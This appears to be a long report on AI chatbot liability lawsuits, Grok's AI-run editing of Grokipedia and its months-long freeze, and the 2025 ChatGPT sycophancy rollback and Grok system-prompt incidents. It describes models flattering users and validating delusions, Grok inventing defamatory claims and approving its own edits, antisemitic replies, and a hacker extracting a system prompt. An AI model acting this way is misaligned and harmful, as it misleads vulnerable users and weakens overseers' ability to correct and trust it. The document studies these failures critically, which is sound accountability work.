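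The comparison works best when a user conceals a plan and asks for ordinary information. OpenAI says this happened before the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage any crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has moved to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

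The comparison is much weaker in the Raines' case. Microsoft did not train Excel to sound sympathetic, and a spreadsheet does not become more encouraging as its user becomes more distressed. OpenAI decides what ChatGPT remembers and when it refers users to a crisis line. OpenAI also uses training to adjust how readily the model agrees with people, and tests the result. In April 2025 it withdrew an update within days because the model had become too agreeable. Developers cannot predict every reply, but they can measure a tendency across thousands of test conversations and reduce it.

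A developer can be liable under product law without knowing exactly what each user is doing. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, points out that a product must be reasonably safe for its foreseeable uses. Developers can foresee that people will ask a fluent chatbot about their health and act on its answers. MacCarthy also doubts that a disclaimer is enough, since a carmaker could not escape liability by announcing that its brakes sometimes fail. OpenAI's general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes is an even weaker defence here, because it does not mention emotional dependence or self-harm.

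Industry lobbyists say strict liability would make innovation hard or impossible in the United States and help China. Liability for every harm that followed a conversation might well have those effects. A rule requiring claimants to identify a safer, feasible design would be much narrower, and would give companies a reason to adopt that design before anyone sued. Gabriel Weil, of the Institute for Law & AI, favours making designers ultimately liable because they employ the people who best understand the risks.

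### Free speech and the choice of remedy

The seriousness of the free-speech objection depends on what a court orders. An order never to discuss suicide would block novels, history lessons and conversations that help people. Age checks, or a limit on how long the model keeps intimate details, would not remove any subject or opinion. An order to make the model less agreeable lies somewhere in between, since training it to challenge a user's delusions changes what it says.

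MacCarthy proposes that a company should be liable for its chatbot's advice if a human who gave the same advice would be, and should have the same free-speech defences as that human. This would keep existing protections for ordinary discussion and prevent companies from gaining extra protection by replacing a human adviser with a chatbot. The proposal is harder to apply to abilities that no human adviser has, such as flattering vulnerable people at every hour of the day and in millions of conversations at once.

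### The difficulty of proving cause

Each family must also show that the chatbot caused the harm. Suicide usually has several causes, and people who are already unwell may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so heavy use before a death does not prove that the chatbot contributed to it. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can relieve others of liability, though there are exceptions.

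Chat logs give families an unusually full record of what the chatbot told the user, but not of what else was happening in that person's life. If OpenAI has kept the model, experts could replay the conversations with a less agreeable version, much as the *New York Times* tested Grok's old system prompts. That could show that a design choice changed the replies, but not that different replies would have saved the person's life.

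Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT are the subject of two lawsuits. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg killing his mother, Suzanne Adams, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. These are separate questions of cause, because a jury could find that the same replies were a substantial cause of one death but not the other. In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, declined to halt the federal case because he doubted that the state case would settle every issue in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

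Juries have recently accepted similar arguments against social media companies. TNW (2026) reports that in March juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable over addiction among minors and awarded $381 million in total. Those verdicts may encourage chatbot companies to settle, but they are weak evidence about whether ChatGPT caused any particular death, because that depends on the person's history and conversations.

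### What developers, users and parents would have to do

If the claimants won on their main arguments, developers would have to test models in long emotional conversations as well as on single questions, warn about specific psychological risks, and limit features that encourage dependence. Florida also wants OpenAI to verify users' ages and get verified parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. One drawback of age verification is that adults might have to identify themselves before asking a private question about their health.

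Some legislators want to write such liability into statute. The federal AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. MultiState reports similar bills in Illinois and New York. It also reports that some states propose joint liability for developers and deployers, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. Such protection would be reasonable only if the practices included tests for the harm in question. Otherwise, a company could qualify by following a general checklist without examining how its model responds to a suicidal user.

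Users would keep some responsibility. Someone who uses a chatbot's answer to attack another person remains criminally liable. MacCarthy thinks a doctor or lawyer who relies on a chatbot should be as responsible for the result as if no AI had been involved. In many states, a court can also reduce an adult's damages for carelessness, for instance if the adult deliberately bypassed a safeguard. A court should expect less care from a child, or from someone whose illness the chatbot allegedly made worse.

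Parents would still have to supervise their children and explain that a sympathetic chatbot is a machine. They can do this only if they know about the conversations and control the settings. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI hides children's conversations from their parents and that the child decides whether any protections apply (a post reproduced in *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman, claims ChatGPT put children at risk* (2026)). OpenAI points to its parental controls. The court will have to determine what those controls did at the time of each alleged harm, and whether a child could bypass them with a false date of birth.

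## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written and edited by a company's AI

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk had called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". Because an encyclopedia article stays in one place, readers can find a mistake, report it and check later whether anyone fixed it. This is harder with chatbot conversations, most of which are private, and with AI search summaries, which can change from one search to the next. The company's chatbot, Grok, writes Grokipedia's articles, judges the corrections that readers suggest and makes the changes, with no human editorial board. For about five months of 2026, there was no working way to get an article corrected.

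### How Grokipedia works

On a podcast four days after the launch, Musk said that his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", according to PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Some articles are near-copies of Wikipedia's and carry its Creative Commons licence, which allows anyone to reuse the text if they credit it. Grok rewrote or generated the rest, which xAI publishes under its own terms. The site started with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026.

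Readers cannot edit Grokipedia's articles directly. techyes' *Grokipedia update editing mess* describes how a reader highlights a passage, clicks "Suggest Edit" and fills in a form with a summary of the change, plus new wording and sources if they have any. The suggestion then appears in a public list as "in review", and Grok approves or rejects it. If Grok approves it, Grok rewrites the passage and marks the suggestion "implemented".

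In late 2025, Grokipedia displayed a total of 22,319 approved edits but gave readers no way to see what they were, which articles they had changed or who had suggested them. The site later added a log of suggested edits and decisions to each article.

*The World According to Grok*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, identifies governance as one of the main differences between Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Musk sets the terms for everything on Grokipedia, while Wikipedia's volunteers make decisions collectively. The company that runs Grokipedia also writes Grok's instructions, so it could change how Grok judges all suggestions on the site at once.

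### One correction on Grokipedia and on Wikipedia

In January 2026 Charlie Savage, a reporter at the *New York Times*, looked up his own Grokipedia entry. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) found the basic biography accurate and more detailed than Wikipedia's, but the section on controversies described articles that did not exist.

According to the entry, Savage wrote an article on 30 July 2020 that quoted selectively from the plea agreement of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer, and a *National Review* writer criticised him for it a few days later. Clinesmith did not enter his plea until 19 August. In the real dispute, later that month, Savage criticised the *National Review* writer, who admitted the main error.

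A reader who goes by the name Virginia Belmont offered to ask for a correction. She was an experienced Wikipedia editor and had already sent Grokipedia more than 100 suggestions. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) reproduces Grok's replies. Belmont first gave Grok a link to Savage's blog post and asked it to confirm what he said and make any necessary corrections to the article. Grok rejected the request as too vague. It also gave the blog little weight as evidence because Savage, the subject of the article, had published it himself.

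This was partly reasonable, because an encyclopedia that changed its articles whenever their subjects complained would soon be full of flattery. But Savage could not offer an independent source, since nobody publishes lists of articles that were never written.

Belmont tried again, challenging a single false claim and citing a US Justice Department press release that showed the date of the plea. This time Grok deleted the claim. It also called Savage's blog post reliable because it came from the subject of the article, the same reason it had given before for treating the post as unreliable. Savage then sent more suggestions himself and eventually got Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims.

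The same correction would have gone differently on Wikipedia.

| | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the claim | The reader asks Grok to do it | The reader can usually delete it directly |
| Burden of proof | The reader must persuade Grok that the claim is false | Anyone who wants to keep the claim must provide a source |
| Who decides | Grok | Other volunteers, who can restore the text |
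| Record | Grok's decision, in a log | Every earlier version, and the account behind each change |
| If the reader disagrees | Send another suggestion | Argue on a public discussion page and ask more editors to join |

Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves, so Savage would have had to ask for the change on the discussion page or leave it to someone like Belmont. Belmont could have deleted the paragraph as soon as she saw that its footnote didn't support it, because Wikipedia's policy on living people tells editors to immediately remove unsourced damaging claims. But false claims can survive for years on Wikipedia pages that few people watch. Grok was often faster at the time, and usually decided within minutes.

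### How the articles differ from Wikipedia's

Savage thinks Grok invented these episodes because its instructions require conservative criticism of every subject, and there was too little real criticism of him to use. He had not seen the instructions, and his entry is only one article. Two studies compared many more articles with their Wikipedia counterparts.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8 percent of the launch collection, between 28 and 30 October 2025. They split each article and its Wikipedia counterpart into short overlapping passages and used a language model to score how similar the passages were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The 56 percent of articles that carried Wikipedia's licence scored 0.90 on average, and the others scored 0.77. Some articles without the licence were copies too. The entry on the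 Mejia power station in India repeated Wikipedia's ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996" without crediting Wikipedia.

Grokipedia's articles about elected politicians and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia than its other articles did. At launch, articles adapted from Wikipedia under its Creative Commons licence came with a public list of Grok's changes. Articles without the licence, which differed more from Wikipedia, had no such list.

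Grokipedia's sources were worse on average than Wikipedia's. Of the Grokipedia articles without Wikipedia's licence, 11.7 percent cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9 percent of their Wikipedia counterparts. Across the whole collection, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither.

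A comparison based on Wikipedia's own blacklist is bound to favour Wikipedia. Triedman was also a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business linked to Wikipedia, though he did the study independently. But reliability scores from outside researchers gave a similar result, with 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations going to higher-quality sites, compared with 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's. Only 0.03 percent of Grokipedia's citations went to sites with very low scores, so few articles can depend on them.

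Citation counts also don't show what an article uses its sources for. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* gives the example of an entry on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory that blames Bill and Hillary Clinton for several deaths. The entry cites InfoWars as an outlet that spread the theory, and InfoWars is a fair source for what it published itself.

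The other large study, *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), started with Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited pages and found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia in November 2025. It combined eight measures of similarity, covering wording, meaning and style, into one score for each pair of articles. The pairs fell into two clear groups, with 34 percent very similar and 66 percent substantially different.

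| Average per article | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 6,280 | 7,662 |
| References per 1,000 words | 35 | 20 |
| Links per 1,000 words | 357 | 24 |
| Reading difficulty, in years of US schooling | 10.7 | 14.5 |

The low number of references seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources as Wikipedia. The studies' different samples probably explain this. Wikipedia's most-edited articles already have plenty of references, while the full launch collection includes many shorter articles that Grok expanded.

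Mohammadi and Yasseri also compared the political leanings of the news outlets that the articles cited. Among the articles that differed from Wikipedia's, Grokipedia's news sources were further to the right on average, especially on religion and history. However, many individual articles cited sources further to the left than Wikipedia's, and the news sources in this group still leaned left overall.

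The method rates each outlet by the politics of the social media users who share it and does not check what the cited article says. Savage's entry cited a CNN column for an accusation against him that the column never made. The method would count this only as a citation of CNN.

### Grok as the judge of its own suggestions

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected suggested edits from a public feed on Grokipedia. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and soon made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. The median decision took roughly three minutes.

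Many of Grok's suggestions seemed to come from trending topics or daily news on X, Musk's social network. On 31 January 2026, it suggested adding a false sentence to the entry on Musk, who owns the company that runs the encyclopedia. According to the sentence, Musk had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but a batch released the day before mentioned him several times. Appearing in the files is not evidence of wrongdoing.

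Grok rejected another of its suggestions, about a dispute between the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a Fox News host, because it would put "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance", and most human editors would probably have rejected it too.

Whatever misled Grok when it wrote a suggestion may mislead it again when it reviews that suggestion, so rejecting a third of its own suggestions doesn't show that Grok is a careful judge. Nor do the acceptance rates show how many decisions were right. Testing that would require checking a sample against independent sources. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-wrote the study of the launch collection, told CJR that he would not trust Grok alone with any type of fact-checking.

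### The freeze from April to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggested edits to Grokipedia had been waiting for more than six weeks, and they set out to measure the delay (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, 2026). Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its most-read pages, so they typed the 10,000 most common title words into its search box, which suggests popular pages for each word. This gave them more than 300,000 pages, of which 34,519 had at least one suggested edit. Those pages had 225,496 suggested edits in total.

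The public feed stopped working first. An archived copy shows it working on 12 January, but by 5 March it returned an error page.

On 14 March, xAI appears to have rewritten the encyclopedia on a large scale. The site had tied each reader's suggestion to a particular passage, and many of those passages had now changed or disappeared. Suggestions that Grok had accepted months earlier then began to appear in the log as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's copy of the log lists ten approved edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales from the week of the launch. The live site now shows nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes. This looks like a software fault rather than an attempt to hide anything.

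Grok's own suggestions stopped in stages between March and mid-April. Grok still approved 12 edits to the ChatGPT article on 24 April, the day readers submitted them. Every later suggestion for that article was still pending in August, and the same pattern appeared on pages about politicians and a second-division football club.

To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, DiResta and Robertson suggested adding a plain fact to the Grokipedia article on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. The article did not mention that SpaceX had sold shares to the public for the first time on 12 June. The researchers got no decision, and other readers had been waiting for one since the day after the sale. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no change in the text of any of them.

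When the findings were published on 5 August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People had submitted an average of 216 a week since April, which would account for only about 3,000 of them, so many of the rest had probably been waiting since before the halt.

Spam does not seem to have caused the problem. Of all the suggestions, 97 percent were labeled as factual updates, and Grok had approved 76.5 percent of the factual edits before the freeze. The label describes the type of edit, not its accuracy, but the approval rate suggests that the system was handling suggestions adequately.

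xAI made no announcement. One frequent contributor said that a member of its staff had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end. The silence affected a few people in particular, because 13 contributors had written 42.6 percent of all the suggestions from humans. One of them had sent in more than 8,000.

Updates resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report, says Grok began to recheck some articles and process readers' suggestions again. The blogger Camestros Felapton (2026), in *Slopopedia lurches back*, noticed that the site now described Andy Burnham as prime minister instead of Mayor of Greater Manchester. Less prominent pages still contained many errors. It is unclear how many of the 13,002 waiting suggestions received a proper decision.

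### What an unreliable log does to accountability

To hold a publisher to account for an article, a person needs to know what the article contained on a given date, who asked for a change and how the publisher responded. Wikipedia's page histories provide most of this information. Grokipedia's edit log is the only substantial public record of how Grok runs the site, and since March it has recorded some past decisions incorrectly.

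A contributor who checks the log today might conclude that Grok rejected a correction it actually made, and submit it again. Researchers who calculate an approval rate from the live log will count some accepted suggestions as rejected, so the 76.5 percent figure may be too low. DiResta and Robertson could identify the relabelling because the Tow Center had saved a copy while the public feed still worked.

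The log could also mislead a court. If Savage had sued xAI for defamation, he would have wanted to show that the false paragraph was online, that xAI had received a complaint, and how long it took to respond. If the log had relabelled Belmont's successful correction, xAI would appear to have refused to remove a falsehood that it had deleted. A reliable record would protect the company as well as the people it writes about.

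Even a complete log of suggested corrections might not help an American public figure prove actual malice. If only Grok reads the suggestions, xAI can argue that no human knew of the error, and during the freeze Grok was not deciding on them either. Robby Starbuck's letters to Google were better evidence because they went to people in its legal department. A company that gives readers a correction form should not benefit from having nobody read the submissions, but someone with a serious complaint about a Grokipedia article would be wise to write to xAI as well as use the form.

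Whether xAI is liable may depend on where a false statement came from. If Grokipedia copied it from a volunteer's writing on Wikipedia, xAI could claim immunity under Section 230. It would have a much weaker claim to immunity for the articles that Grok invented and attributed to Savage.

Wikipedia's accountability depends much less on liability. Section 230 generally protects its host, the Wikimedia Foundation, and most volunteers use pseudonyms. Someone defamed on Wikipedia may therefore have no one they can practically sue, but they can get the claim removed and see which account added it. An identifiable company runs Grokipedia, so a lawsuit is easier to start, but for five months the site offered no working way to change an article's text.

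### How the articles reach other chatbots

Many people read Grokipedia's content without visiting the site, because chatbots that search the web retrieve its articles. In March 2026 the marketing-data company Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems. They appeared most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, and less often in Gemini, Copilot and AI Overviews. Wikipedia had about 25 million citations, roughly 70 times as many.

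The site's direct audience is harder to measure. The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that it had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Grokipedia's counter had recorded more than 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama alone since the launch. Nine months at the June rate would be only about 60 million visits to the whole site, so the counter probably includes a lot of automated traffic.

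Someone who opens a Grokipedia article may notice that it is repetitive or badly sourced, but a chatbot usually restates a claim from the article in one clear sentence with a link, without those warning signs. Taha Yasseri, who co-wrote the comparison of the most-edited articles, warns in Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge* that "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability". During the freeze, a chatbot that relied on Grokipedia could have told people that Burnham was still a mayor after he had become prime minister.

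When Grokipedia copies a mistake from Wikipedia, a chatbot that finds it in both places may treat this as confirmation from two sources. If a volunteer then corrects Wikipedia, the copy can keep the error. The person it concerns has to find both versions, and may also have to complain to the company whose chatbot repeated it. xAI should answer for what it publishes, but OpenAI and Google decide whether their systems treat Grokipedia as a source. They could rank it lower for claims about living people, or stop using it for recent events while it is frozen.

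### The case for Grokipedia

Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some basis. Earlier research summarised by Mohammadi and Yasseri found a modest left-leaning slant that faded over time, gaps in coverage, and descriptions of people that varied with their ideology and gender. In the experiment with the small model Qwen3-8B, political text from Wikipedia tilted the model towards left-leaning users, which gives the complaint some further support.

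Some of what Grok adds is useful. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles about him. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700 words, but thought they dwelt on trivial events, gave too little attention to bigger ones and included no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's article was 5,600 words and explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times, but it also had new details and context from obscure websites. Adair thinks the AI can add balance where an article needs it.

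Adair counted 32 errors in one Grokipedia article, about one for every 175 words, although the page was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Grok seemed to have made up only seven of them. A separate article merged his career with that of a baseball player of the same name. Adair concludes that Wikipedia's overworked volunteers could use AI to find material, which supports using AI as a research assistant more than as the editor in charge.

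Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and is now one of its best-known critics, reached a similarly mixed view at the launch. In his piece *Grokipedia*, he called the number of articles impressive and most of them substantial, and thought readers could already learn a lot from the site. He also found false claims about himself, including an invented reason for his conversion to Christianity. As an example of improved style, Triedman and Mantzarlis cite the entry on the Canadian actress Ellen David, where Grok replaced a very long sentence listing her films with a summary and a table.

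A broader argument is that competition is itself a check. Wikipedia has had few serious rivals. Quillette (2026) lists Citizendium, Conservapedia, Everipedia and others, and reports that a handful of enthusiasts now maintain most of them. An AI can write millions of articles without recruiting volunteers, so Grokipedia could put more pressure on Wikipedia than these sites did. If Grokipedia covered a subject better, Wikipedia's editors would have a reason to improve their own article.

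Competition works less well for the people the articles describe. Savage could not move his biography to a better encyclopedia, and he had reason to worry about the false claims even if he never used the site again. Readers can switch, but only if they notice an article is wrong, and people who get the information through a chatbot may not realise where it came from. Grokipedia also provides only weak independent competition while so many of its articles are copies of Wikipedia's.

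Wikipedia's biases are also easier to challenge than Grokipedia's. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes how Wikipedia's volunteers argue over wording, check sources and settle disputes in public, a slow and sometimes messy process. Sanger, for example, has argued that Wikipedia should treat the *Epoch Times*, a right-wing newspaper, as a reliable source. Wikipedia publishes its source ratings and the discussions behind them, so he can dispute a specific decision and try to persuade the volunteers to change it. A Grokipedia reader can see which sources an article cites and how Grok answered a suggestion, but can only take a disagreement to Grok.

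Wikipedia's openness does not guarantee a fair result. Public arguments favour people who have spare time and know the rules well, and a dominant group of editors can win for years. But outsiders can study how that happened, and researchers could measure Wikipedia's slant partly because its full history is available. LSE Impact Blog's *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025) describes Grokipedia as a top-down claim to authority over knowledge, and raises the concern that a few technology companies are gaining control over how people get information, with little transparency or accountability. The freeze supports that concern, since xAI was able to stop all corrections for months without giving a reason.

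### Stable logs, human review and a right to correction

The researchers who documented these problems do not argue that an AI encyclopedia is a bad idea. DiResta and Robertson think one with human involvement could cover events and people more broadly and in more depth, and they want its record to be stable enough for people to hold the encyclopedia accountable. Mohammadi and Yasseri call for transparency and sustained human oversight.

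A stable log would be the easiest of these to provide. Grokipedia could give each suggestion a permanent number and save the passage before and after the change. A later rewrite would add a new entry and leave the old decisions unchanged. The log should also record which version of Grok made each decision, so researchers could see whether its judgments changed after an update. xAI would still control the record, so an outside archive or library should keep a regular copy. The Tow Center did this by chance for a few months, until the public feed stopped working.

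Human editors could review only the changes that readers suggest, rather than all six million articles. DiResta and Robertson's data contain roughly 90,000 suggestions from humans before the freeze, or about 3,600 a week. If each took 20 minutes to check, that would be 1,200 hours of work a week, enough for about 30 full-time editors. Reviewing only the suggestions that Grok rejects would take about a third as many editors. Both estimates are rough because the data do not cover every page, but a large AI company could afford either option. It could start with articles about living people, and with its owner's entry, where its conflict of interest is most obvious.

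Human reviewers would not necessarily be neutral. If xAI hired them, they might hesitate to correct an article about Musk or one of his companies. Publishing the reasons for their decisions would help, as would letting people appeal to someone outside the company when an article accuses them of something serious.

A right to correction would give the affected person more than a suggestion form does. EU data protection law already lets people demand correction of inaccurate personal data, though an encyclopedia might try to use the exceptions for journalism and similar work. A more specific rule could require the publisher to answer within a fixed time, give reasons and have a person review the complaint. It should also put the burden of proof on the publisher when no source supports a damaging claim.

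Politicians and rich people could use such a right to remove accurate criticism. Allowing them only to demand a source would limit this, because well-sourced criticism would stay and the public log would show who had tried to delete it. Under that rule, Savage would not have needed a Justice Department press release to show that he had never written the article of 30 July 2020. He could have asked xAI to produce it, and the company would have had to delete the passage when it could not.

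## Changes to Grok and ChatGPT in 2025 that their makers reversed

xAI gave no explanation when Grokipedia stopped updating for five months. A year earlier, three changes to chatbots had produced replies so strange that the companies withdrew them within days and published explanations. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. In May xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, and in July it praised Hitler. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the companies' own statements.

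### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users, AI experts and former executives raised concerns, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model supported delusions.

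The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to sample requests, "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

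Before OpenAI released the new version, some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, although its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, discourages flattery. The company trusted the user trial, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was a poor way to detect flattery because it measured whether people liked the answers.

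By Sunday evening OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the flattering model for up to five days.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It said no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected only a subtle change, and that its release notes had said too little. The company promised to test for flattery, treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

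### Grok's replies about "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then kept raising the claim, disputed by journalists, courts and human rights groups, that white South African farmers are victims of genocide. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites Grok's reply to someone who had asked about a baseball player's salary.

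Users and journalists noticed the change quickly because Grok's replies on X are public. The replies it caused stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting its statement late on 15 May.

xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process and broken its policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks on employees who edit the prompt, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. But it did not name the person responsible, publish the added text or explain how it had escaped review.

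A version of the text circulated, but it came from Grok. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes it as an instruction to accept the genocide claim as real and to reflect that view even in answers to unrelated queries. This fits what Grok did, and a model can sometimes repeat its prompt accurately, but the group warns that Grok may have made the text up.

xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that in February Grok briefly censored sources that mentioned Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. If both accounts are true, xAI's controls failed twice in the same way. If either is false, the company approved an instruction that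 it later disowned. Outsiders could not tell, because only xAI had the records.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated software that runs before the Grok bot writes its reply, and the update restored old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without encouragement from users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then switched off the bot's replies.

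xAI's engineers looked for the cause by testing the instructions separately, and they blamed three lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. The result, xAI said, was that Grok echoed hateful posts already in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

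Most reviewers would have worried only about the first of these lines. A bank could reasonably tell its chatbot to match a customer's tone and sound human. Although anyone can read a system prompt, predicting its effects usually requires running the model.

On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. In its apology late on 11 July, xAI put more of the blame on its own instructions to Grok. The company said it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system, and was publishing the new prompt.

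After Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI deleted the 6 July instruction to be politically incorrect from the chatbot's published prompt. It restored the instruction on 15 July, according to the *New York Times*.

### What a prompt reveals and training hides

A system prompt is a few lines or pages of ordinary text. Anyone who has it can remove a line, ask the model the same questions again and see what changes. xAI's engineers did this in July, and the *New York Times* did it with Grok's old prompts. Training instead makes small adjustments to billions of numbers inside the model, so nobody can find a line about flattering users to remove and test.

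An outsider who looked for the cause of ChatGPT's flattery in its system prompt could easily have been misled. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had used a trick to extract the system prompt from the flattering version. He compared it with the prompt used after the rollback and found differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI traced the problem to training. It had edited the prompt on Sunday night to try to fix the flattery, so some of the differences may have come from that edit.

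Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the model clearly had different goals from those OpenAI had set, since the Model Spec has a whole section against such behaviour. Adler could use the document as a standard to judge the model by, but he could not have learned about the thumbs-up signal from it.

The AI Futures Project similarly argues that publishing prompts would stop an impulsive executive from using them to bias a chatbot unnoticed, but that a company with a patient plan to manipulate public opinion could use training instead. This would be subtler, and rules about prompts would not cover it. The group therefore wants companies to publish their behaviour documents as well.

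A company could publish one document and train its model on another. The AI Futures Project thinks ordinary corporate law would deter this, especially if the law also protected whistleblowers. That is plausible for a secret set of instructions, because an employee who saw it would know that the public version was a lie. Such laws would help less with a fault like ChatGPT's, because the staff who added the thumbs-up signal were not hiding anything and did not expect it to make the model flatter users.

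### Whether xAI kept publishing Grok's prompts

By November 2025 xAI's GitHub page included system prompts for many of its products. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight companies in *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The comparison lists xAI's prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and the feature that explains posts, plus text that xAI adds when other businesses use its models. Anthropic was the only other company in the comparison that published the prompts of its leading chatbot.

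The page was useful while xAI maintained it. In July 2025, Grok 4 was telling people that its surname was Hitler after finding jokes about "MechaHitler" online. xAI wrote an instruction to stop this, and the programmer Simon Willison could quote it from the page. xAI instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them (Willison, 2025). xAI later added the words "even when asked".

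The published text was also incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts, appeared nowhere in the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically.

Even an up-to-date prompt file would omit the posts and web pages that Grok retrieves, its output filters and everything it learned in training. Users cannot always fill these gaps by asking the chatbot. Grok 4 Heavy, which costs $300 a month, appeared to refuse to show its prompt. Willison later thought this might have been a display fault. He also thought that a prompt it did seem to reveal might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok's prompt.

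xAI then stopped updating the file. A list of its GitHub projects from September 2026 (xAI) gives 18 November 2025 as the date of the last change to Grok's prompts, although the company had updated other projects on the list as recently as 10 September. In those ten months it released Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6, and it is hard to believe that none of them needed a new prompt. In April 2026 Willison (2026) already described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat systems. Grok 4.7 followed later in September, and nobody should assume that a text from November 2025 describes the Grok that people use in December 2026.

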